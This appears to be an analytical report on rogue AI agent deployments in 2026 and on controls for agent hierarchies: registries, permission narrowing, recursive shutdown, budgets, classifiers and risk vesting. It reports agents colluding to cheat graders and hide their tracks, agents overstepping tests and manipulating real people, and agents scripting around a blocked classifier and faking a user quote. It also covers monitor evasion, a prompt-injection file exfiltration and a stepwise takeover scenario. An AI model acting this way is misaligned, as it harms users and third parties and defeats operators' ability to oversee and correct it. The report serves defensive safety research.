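METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026, but had not published a second report by early December. Its newest major assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at one company. The best cross-company evidence on rogue deployments is therefore nine months old and predates Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

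Newer tests suggest that agents have become somewhat stealthier. LinuxArena measures how often a model can complete a covert task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts with its written reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, succeeded in 15% in both settings against an older monitor. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview, partly because it now uses a stronger monitor. That conclusion seems fair for now, but the comparison shows that the monitor had to improve to keep pace.

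The events at OpenAI also fit METR's view that agents could not withstand a serious response. The agents there made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI stopped the tests on the day of the alert that led it to Hugging Face. But OpenAI had seen signs of the problem since May, so a company that could defeat a rogue deployment might still take two months to start investigating it.

### How much of a warning it was

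Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the METR study and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, considers the attack a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Writing in a personal capacity in late August, Cotra compared it with the typical case of cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. In the attack, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on ways to undermine the scoring and cover their tracks. Cotra felt that this was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

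Cotra's route to takeover starts inside an AI company:

- Agents establish a lasting, hidden deployment.
- They draw newer, more capable models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
- The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls the development of later models.
- Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which gives the group a way to seize power by force.

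Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the first of these within about six months, by the end of February 2027, but did not predict that a takeover would happen by then.

"More than halfway" is hard to evaluate because it combines several different changes into a single measure. The number of agents and the degree of cooperation jumped. The agents' aims changed much less, since they were still trying to pass a test. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but argues that they easily could have been if they had focused on fooling people instead of an automated scorer. That is plausible, though METR had found in the spring that agents were poor at sustained deception even when asked to try.

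The later stages also depend on how much work companies hand over, and there is some evidence for Cotra's concern about this. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders will struggle to check how fast this is progressing, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment.

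The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a much less dramatic view. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, he argues that small misunderstandings build up over thousands of rounds of an agent's loop and can leave the program pursuing a garbled version of its original goal. He therefore blames companies for connecting such programs to powerful tools and leaving them unsupervised. He wants regulators to constrain these systems and hold companies strictly liable for the damage the systems do.

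Newport first described the agents at OpenAI as though a few main programs had each started many helpers, which is how swarms in ordinary coding products work. Readers objected that the agents had been separate, and on 1 September Newport added a correction based on METR's report. The correction settled the main disagreement about what had happened. Newport also noted that the main model's training for cooperation made the messages somewhat less surprising, and OpenAI's account supports this.

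A second unresolved factual dispute is whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached a decision. Newport argues that it may not, and that models trained on science fiction will sometimes write like characters in it. Research on reasoning models supports the first point, so a sinister sentence in a transcript is weak evidence of a sinister aim. But METR found that on hard tasks the models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The agents' written beliefs also help explain what they did. They spent days trying to fool a grader that existed only in their reasoning, which would be a strange coincidence if that reasoning hadn't influenced their actions.

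Newport and Cotra disagree most about the future. Newport expects that systems of this kind "will not be the future of AI", so companies could stop running dangerous experiments without giving up much. If that is right, Cotra's path to catastrophe would stop early, because companies wouldn't hand over their research to agents. But Claude Code and Codex are built on the same kind of loop, and people give them long jobs because the results are useful. Newport's forecast looks like the weaker part of the argument, and the claim that companies are responsible for what they connect these programs to doesn't depend on it.

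### Anthropic's revised rating

Anthropic has also become more worried, though far less so than Cotra. In February 2026, it argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 taking actions that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". On 14 August, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", and it kept that rating for Mythos 5.1 in September. Misalignment means aims or habits in a model that its developer did not intend.

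The reason was uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic believed that its detailed arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but it had become less sure of them. This response is reasonable, because a company that takes months to notice that its models broke into real systems during tests has reason to doubt its ability to notice such problems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the low rating on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that known problems would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone undetected. If that last claim were wrong, the report rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on Anthropic being right about what its models are like, and less on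 its ability to stop them.

The rating covers Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses heavily for coding and other agent work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Including an unreleased model is appropriate, since a rogue deployment inside an AI company could begin with a model the public never sees. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds it odd that Anthropic's report still leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. Anthropic also chose the rating before analysing a serious incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, and on 9 September the company still described that analysis as planned.

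Cotra and Anthropic can both be right, because they are mostly assessing different things. Anthropic rated the danger from particular models under its current safeguards, while Cotra forecast what later models would be able to do. They would directly disagree if Anthropic still rated the risk as low for a model that could maintain a hidden deployment.

### Harm without a hostile aim

Large-scale harm may not require agents to have goals their operators would find sinister. Moody (2026), in the technology site Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

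The incident at the AI Security Institute shows how much harm an agent can cause while pursuing a narrow task. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Moody reports that agents in the test created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. The test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so such behaviour should be much less common in ordinary use.

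Even rare errors add up when enough agents are running. If 10,000 organisations each ran 1,000 agents a day, and one agent in a million deleted something irreplaceable, there would be ten such losses a day, or 3,650 a year. These losses would be spread across thousands of organisations, so they would be harmful but probably not catastrophic.

The danger would be greater if the losses happened at once. Many of those organisations would use the same few models, which would tend to make the same mistakes. A faulty update to a widely used program could lead agents everywhere to attempt the same harmful repair at the same time. If some of them managed hospitals or power grids, people could die before anyone understood the problem, even if no agent had hidden anything or sought power.

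This outcome needs fewer assumptions than Cotra's, and small versions of it have already happened, including a false police tip and unwanted card payments. A catastrophe of this kind is still speculative. It would require organisations to give agents control of critical systems without backups or independent limits, because the agents would not be trying to defeat those protections. Unclear responsibility makes such carelessness more likely, because the model's developer, the harness's maker and the operator can each assume another is checking.

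Harmless incidents could also make a hostile group harder to catch. If staff regularly find forgotten subagents and unauthorised scripts that were created only to finish a job, they will start to expect an innocent explanation. Something similar may have happened in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue despite the message board.

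## Proposals for monitoring and limiting self-built organisations

An operator can control an agent tree when an agent starts, gains a permission, spends money or acts. Researchers and companies have proposed controls for each of these points, and some are already in products. Few tests have covered agents that build their own hierarchies, so much of the case for these controls depends on what they would have done in the incidents of 2026.

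### Knowing which agents exist

Much of this work goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), in which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would show that an AI agent was involved in an interaction and which agent it was. They also considered agents that people run outside any large company's service, and suggested that companies supplying computing and online tools could help apply the same measures to them.

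In an agent tree, each identifier must belong to only one agent. A registry lists the identifiers in use and the person responsible for each, and a lineage record shows which agent started which. A shared event log lists all the agents' actions in chronological order, so investigators don't have to match separate transcripts by their wording.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call for most of these records in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for Australia's industry department. They want a separate identifier for each running agent, because two subagents with the same model and role otherwise look identical in a log. Each identifier should be linked to a named owner, and agents should have their own accounts instead of using a user's. According to Reid and colleagues, mature standards already cover the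 technology for this, so the remaining problem is how organisations use it.

Even with a complete log, an investigator may not be able to tell who caused a failure. Reid and colleagues point out that some harm has no decisive step, because it results from many actions that each looked reasonable. The investigator can then attribute the harm only to the group.

The log also needs to cover shared files. In the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital environment, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of who created the file, and from what, would have exposed the mistake. Such records would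 also have shown OpenAI's agents leaving notes for each other in Artifactory.

Identifiers do little good if an agent can remove them, as Fable 5.1 apparently tried to do with the setting that marks a child session. A stronger design would tie the identifier to something the agent needs, such as access to the model. A request without a valid identifier would get no answer, so an agent would gain nothing by deleting its identifier.

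Claude Cowork has part of such a design. Its agents' code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. For each session, the machine receives a token with limited powers, which can be revoked without affecting the user's login. However, a token for a whole session doesn't distinguish the subagents within it. Anthropic also considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user.

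### Narrowing authority at each step

A registry shows that an agent exists but doesn't restrict it. Reid and colleagues therefore propose reducing permissions at each delegation. A parent agent would give a subagent only the permissions its subtask requires, and never more than the parent has itself.

In the earlier example of an agent asked to cut storage costs, the first agent might have permission to read and delete files but give the subagent that looks for unused data permission only to read them. Agents further down then couldn't delete anything, however badly the instructions had changed as they were passed down. This works only if the harness enforces the limits. Claude Code's most permissive mode does nearly the opposite, because every subagent inherits that mode.

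Reid and colleagues also recommend a new check before every privileged action, because the situation may have changed during a delay or handover. The check guards against a "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permissions to do something for another agent that lacks them. If the operator withdraws a permission during a long job, the change should interrupt agents already at work.

A fresh check has to use a record that the agent can't write to. For example, a check against the user's actual messages would have caught the quotation that Fable 5.1 invented to delete a job.

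The drawback of narrow permissions is that the parent must predict what a subtask will need. If it predicts badly, the subagent has to stop and ask a person for approval. To reduce these interruptions, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, suggest that the operator set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then revise them after inspecting the results. They argue that reviewing every action live defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms.

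Their main example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. The head can't read every reply but can decide in advance which messages the agent must pass on. In a deep tree, the harness would have to deliver such rules directly to every subagent, because a parent agent could leave them out of its instructions. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account, and Reid and colleagues support their controls mostly with analysis, so neither group shows how well these measures work in practice.

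### Stopping every descendant

Subagents that keep running after their parent stops need a separate control. Reid and colleagues propose *recursive shutdown*, in which a parent that stops signals its subagents to stop, and they pass the signal on to their own subagents.

A parent that crashes may never send its subagents the signal to stop, so the proposal also limits how long each agent can run. With a limit of 30 minutes, an orphaned subagent can waste at most half an hour of computing time. The timer has to run outside the subagent, or the subagent could extend it. If both the signal and the timer fail, caps on the number of agents and their resource use limit the damage.

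These controls suit trees in which subagents run as separate processes. They would have helped less at OpenAI, where the agents had no common parent and left notes that remained after the agents stopped running.

### Limiting the size of the tree

Caps on the depth of a hierarchy and the number of subagents are already standard in products such as Claude Code. They are easy to enforce for any agent that starts through the harness, and they stop a hierarchy from growing out of control whatever the cause, but it is hard to decide where to set them.

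Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants governments to outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That limit may be about right for a person who follows the work as it happens. But OpenAI had just used some 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and a ban would have prevented this. Limiting the number of agents would not guarantee safety either, since single agents carried out the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

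Reid and colleagues would instead match the workload to the reviewers' capacity. An organisation would set an hourly limit on the number of requests each reviewer can properly check, and pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the queue exceeds it. If 70 subagents each sent two requests an hour to a reviewer who could check 60, more than half would have to wait. The organisation could test the limit by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

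Budgets limit size less directly. *AESP* (Jian Sheng Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend money. The protocol allows five levels of delegation by default, and a subagent can do only what its parent may do. The subagent's spending limit comes out of the parent's remaining budget, and everything it spends also counts against the parent.

Suppose the owner gives the first agent $100. The agent reserves $40 for a subagent, which reserves $10 of that for a subagent of its own. However many agents they create, the tree can't spend more than $100. A cap that starts afresh for each agent, like OpenClaw's, doesn't set a shared limit like this. But AESP's budget doesn't limit how fast the agents spend, so a burst of permitted payments could use up a day's allowance within seconds.

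AESP also requires the human owner to sign a certificate for every subagent. This would give an operator a complete list of authorised agents, but a search with 70 subagents would need 70 signatures. Claude Code's users readily approve permission requests, so owners would probably sign most of these certificates without checking them carefully. Jian Sheng Wang acknowledges that AESP has no defence against this yet.

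The AESP software exists, and its code has 208 tests. A planned evaluation will use 1,500 artificial requests to test whether the software blocks at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Wang has not published results.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent less freedom. Before work begins, trusted software divides the job into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each a one-time token budget. The agent can plan as it likes within a subtask, but it can't create new subtasks with their own budgets, and retrying a subtask doesn't renew its budget. Interrupted work draws on a shared reserve that never refills.

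Chen and colleagues report that their system limited total token use when outsiders tried to waste the agent's tokens with oversized files or endless error messages, and that it preserved performance on ordinary tasks. The same token accounting should restrain an agent that wastes tokens unprompted, such as one that keeps starting unnecessary helpers. However, an operator who fixes every subtask in advance gives up much of the flexibility of self-built hierarchies.

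### Checking actions before they run

A classifier evaluates each action before the harness runs it, so it can try to block harmful actions that a budget would allow. Claude Code's auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions in Anthropic's small test, and it wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. It also blocked several of Fable 5.1's workarounds, which gives it the best record on real incidents of any control described here.

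A persistent agent gets more than one chance. If each new approach had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of four would succeed is

$$1 - 0.83^4 \approx 53\%$$

The harness can prevent this by stopping the agent after a few refusals and calling a person. It also needs to stop the agent when the classifier is unavailable, since Fable 5.1 responded to one such outage by writing a script to get around it.

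Even a good classifier can miss harmful actions that look legitimate. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that hid an instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing unusual for the classifier to detect. A classifier could miss a harmful order from a parent agent to its subagent for much the same reason.

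Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outside address or keeping the passwords out of reach. It therefore treats the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox. Sandboxing also helps people pay attention, because Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often once a sandbox confined its commands. But isolation can also hide an agent from its operator. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators have to retrieve its logs afterwards.

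### Agents that report other agents

Agents see far more of other agents' work than people do, and some researchers want them to report what they see. Krishnan's essay *How to control an agent swarm* (2026), prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, names whistleblowing as one remedy.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways to have agents report collusion. Working agents could earn a bounty when an overseer confirms their report, or separate agents could observe messages and shared memory without taking part in the work. Bounties encourage false accusations. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which concerns collusion among robots and other physical agents, would make the reporter pay a deposit that it loses if the report proves invalid. If the report is valid, the reporter would appear to receive the same penalty as the agents it reported but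 would get its money back, so the others couldn't tell who had informed on them. Bounties and deposits both depend on agents responding to payments, and an agent concerned only with finishing its task might ignore them.

The agents at OpenAI had no obvious person to tell, and none is known to have alerted anyone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also suggests that the agents that knew most about the misconduct were the least likely to report it, because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

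Giving agents a way to report problems seems to change how they behave. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models programming problems with defective tests. The agents could cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or altering the tests. Some agents received a tool for reporting defects, a written policy against cheating, or both.

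| What the agent received | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and all the remaining cases came from two of Google's Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before. The study used only nine defective problems, and its agents were reporting a broken test, which is easier than reporting another agent. The result is still relevant to the message board, where most discussion concerned tasks that no model had ever solved. An agent that could report an impossible task and stop would have had less reason to look for accomplices.

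Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents' warnings to each other affect cheating. Agents saw their teammates' earlier solutions to a problem with a faulty test. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 12 of 80 did, and after two warnings, only two did.

Among agents that had been warned, 82% still cheated when an automated check had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An honest agent's note in the shared record barely reduced copying, whereas a warning in the team chat cut it sharply. Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work.

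Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differ greatly. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An operator who relies on peer reporting should therefore test the models used in the agent tree.

What an agent reports may also depend on what it expects to happen as a result. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study of seven models by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz. It suggests that an agent acting as a manager may review another agent inaccurately if a bad review could get that agent shut down. An operator would be unwise to make shutdown depend on a single agent's report, or to treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing is wrong.

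### Progressive Risk Vesting

Davenport's limit counts every agent, including those that only read and think. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang (2026) proposes limiting only the agents that can do irreversible harm. The scheme, Progressive Risk Vesting, lets agents search as widely as computing limits allow but makes them share a risk budget.

Every agent starts in a sandbox, where it can reason, read task files, write drafts and start more agents. The operator defines the catastrophe to prevent, and controls outside the agents must make it impossible for them to cause it from inside the sandbox. An agent has to request a production password or permission to deploy code from a *governor*, software that the agents can't alter. Wang calls the moment when the agent gains such a power *activation*.

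The whole tree starts with a risk budget δ, the highest acceptable probability that the run causes the catastrophe. For each request, the governor first applies fixed rules about permissions and destinations. It then calculates a charge at least as large as the probability that this activation causes the catastrophe. If the budget covers the charge, the governor deducts it and grants the request. Otherwise, it refuses or asks for a narrower request. A refused request leaves the budget unchanged, a retry needs a new charge, and human approval doesn't exempt a request from the charge.

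If the budget is 1% and each deployment uses 0.2%, the tree can make five deployments, whether it contains ten agents or 10,000. A parent can pass part of the budget to a subagent but can't copy it.

The charges guarantee an upper limit on the total risk. Let Hᵢ be the event that activation i causes the catastrophe, aᵢ its charge, and Fᵢ₋₁ everything the governor knows before approving it. Then

$$P(\text{any harm}) \le \sum_i P(H_i) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[P(H_i \mid F_{i-1})\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i a_i\right] \le \delta$$

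The first step holds because the chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum of the events' separate chances. The second averages the risk of each activation over all the ways the run could have reached that point. The third replaces each risk with its charge, which is at least as large, and the fourth holds because the governor keeps the total charge within the budget. If the number of activations is unlimited, the same argument covers the first n, and n can grow indefinitely.

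The proof does not assume that agents fail independently, so the limit holds even if they share a blind spot, provided that the charges account for it. The limit also holds regardless of how large the tree grows or whether agents change their plans along the way.

The charges are difficult to set. Suppose half of all branches are harmless and the other half each carry a 0.4% risk. A monitor that can't tell them apart charges 0.2% for each, which is correct on average. But a parent might mainly pass on requests from difficult branches, and these might be the dangerous ones. Each activation would then carry a 0.4% risk, and five together would carry nearly 2%, about twice the budget. Wang therefore requires each charge to reflect how the agents selected the request.

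The paper doesn't show how to obtain such charges, and a score from a trained monitor isn't enough. An operator would need about 1,500 comparable trials without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from direct testing, that a type of activation has a risk below 0.2%.

Charging at activation, rather than whenever an agent starts, lets a system compare more candidates before selecting one. In a simulation, Wang gave each run a budget of 5% and charged 1% per branch. Charging at the start allowed at most five candidates, while charging only the selected one made it worthwhile to create 14. Choosing from this larger set raised the average result by about 6%, after subtracting the cost of the extra candidates.

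Wang also examines how authority spreads if no shared budget stops it. Suppose each agent with authority creates four candidates, and each candidate gains authority with probability s. Each agent with authority has a probability p of causing the catastrophe itself. Let h be the probability that such an agent and all its descendants cause no harm. Then

$$h = (1-p)(1-s+sh)^4$$

For a tree to be harmless, the agent at the top must cause no harm (probability 1 − p), and each of its four candidates must either gain no authority (probability 1 − s) or gain it and have a harmless tree below it (probability sh). The total risk is 1 − h, using the largest solution for h between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for two values of p.

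| Chance that a candidate gains authority | Average number of children with authority | Total risk if p is 1 in 10,000 | Total risk if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 91% | 91% |

At 0.2, authority tends to die out. A tree has five agents with authority on average, so the total risk is about five times that of one agent. At 0.25, each agent with authority replaces itself on average, and some trees grow very large before they die out. At 0.5, about 9% of trees die out early. The rest grow forever, and an agent in each one eventually causes the catastrophe, so making each agent 100 times safer has almost no effect on the total risk.

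The 91% figure assumes a tree with no depth limit. With a limit of five levels below the first agent, a tree in the last row would average 63 agents with authority, and the total risk would be about 0.6%. A simple depth cap can therefore greatly reduce the risk, although the right cap depends on how dangerous each agent is.

The branching model also assumes that agents fail independently and that the chance of gaining authority is the same everywhere in the tree. Real subagents often run on the same model, so they can share defects. If there were a 1% chance of a shared defect that always caused the catastrophe, the total risk would be at least 1%, however safe the agents were otherwise. The budget's guarantee doesn't depend on these assumptions, but it does require valid charges and a working sandbox.

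Wang's numerical tests were all synthetic and involved no language models, and Wang states that they don't estimate the safety of real agents. A fair trial would give agents disposable programming environments and a simulated bank, then compare the scheme with unrestricted delegation.

Progressive Risk Vesting could have caught Fable 5.1's attempt to start a session with its checks off, since that was a request for more authority. But its guarantee would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be confined, and the scheme would have charged them nothing until they asked for a power. They escaped through the file store without asking.

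### Agents that start somewhere else

Nearly every one of these proposals controls a particular channel, so an agent that starts or acts through another channel may escape it.

| Control | What it sees | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Caps in the harness | Calls to the subagent tool | An agent started from the terminal |
| Registry and lineage record | Agents that someone registers | An agent that nobody registers |
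| AESP | Payments through its own software | Spending through a stored key |
| Bounded Autonomy | Calls through its gateway | Calls made with other credentials |
| Action classifier | Commands that the harness submits to it | Later commands from a script it allowed |
| Progressive Risk Vesting | Requests to the governor | An agent that gets out of the sandbox |

The designers mostly acknowledge this. Jian Sheng Wang says AESP's guarantee does not hold if an agent can reach the signing functions directly, and Chen and colleagues assume that nobody can bypass their gateway. These are large assumptions, because the agents that bypass a control are likely to include those an operator most needs to find.

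One reply is to control access to models, which every agent needs and most of which run on a provider's computers. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the platform holds the credentials for models and tools, and every call goes through the gateway. A script that started an agent outside the harness therefore could not reach a model. This would have stopped the Codex session that kept going on stored keys, but only if the user had moved those keys out of the project's settings file.

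Anthropic built a similar barrier after a security researcher found a gap in Claude Cowork. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own. A malicious file contained an attacker's key to Anthropic's services, and Claude followed the file's instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic now rejects any request from the machine that doesn't carry the machine's own session token. This check should also stop an agent inside the machine from using a key it has found to run another Claude. It wouldn't stop an agent from running a small open-weight model on the machine itself, though such a model would be less capable.

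An operator can also compare the provider's bill with its own records. If the registered agents account for 970 million tokens and the bill shows a billion, something else used the other 30 million. This comparison takes little effort and doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation, but it detects hidden agents only after they have run, and only if they used the operator's account.

Another reply is that an operator doesn't have to find every agent if unknown agents have no power. Under Progressive Risk Vesting, an unregistered agent in a sound sandbox can't deploy code or read a password. The operator then has to protect a few credentials and exits from the sandbox instead of tracking thousands of agents. This seems the most promising approach because it also covers agents that start in ways nobody predicted.

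However, it relies heavily on the sandbox and the governor. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well in its products, while the failures were in the parts it had built itself. A governor for agent trees would also be new, custom-built software.

A sandbox and a governor might also not stop registered agents from organising with each other, as the agents at OpenAI did. Those agents needed only a place where they could see each other's writing.
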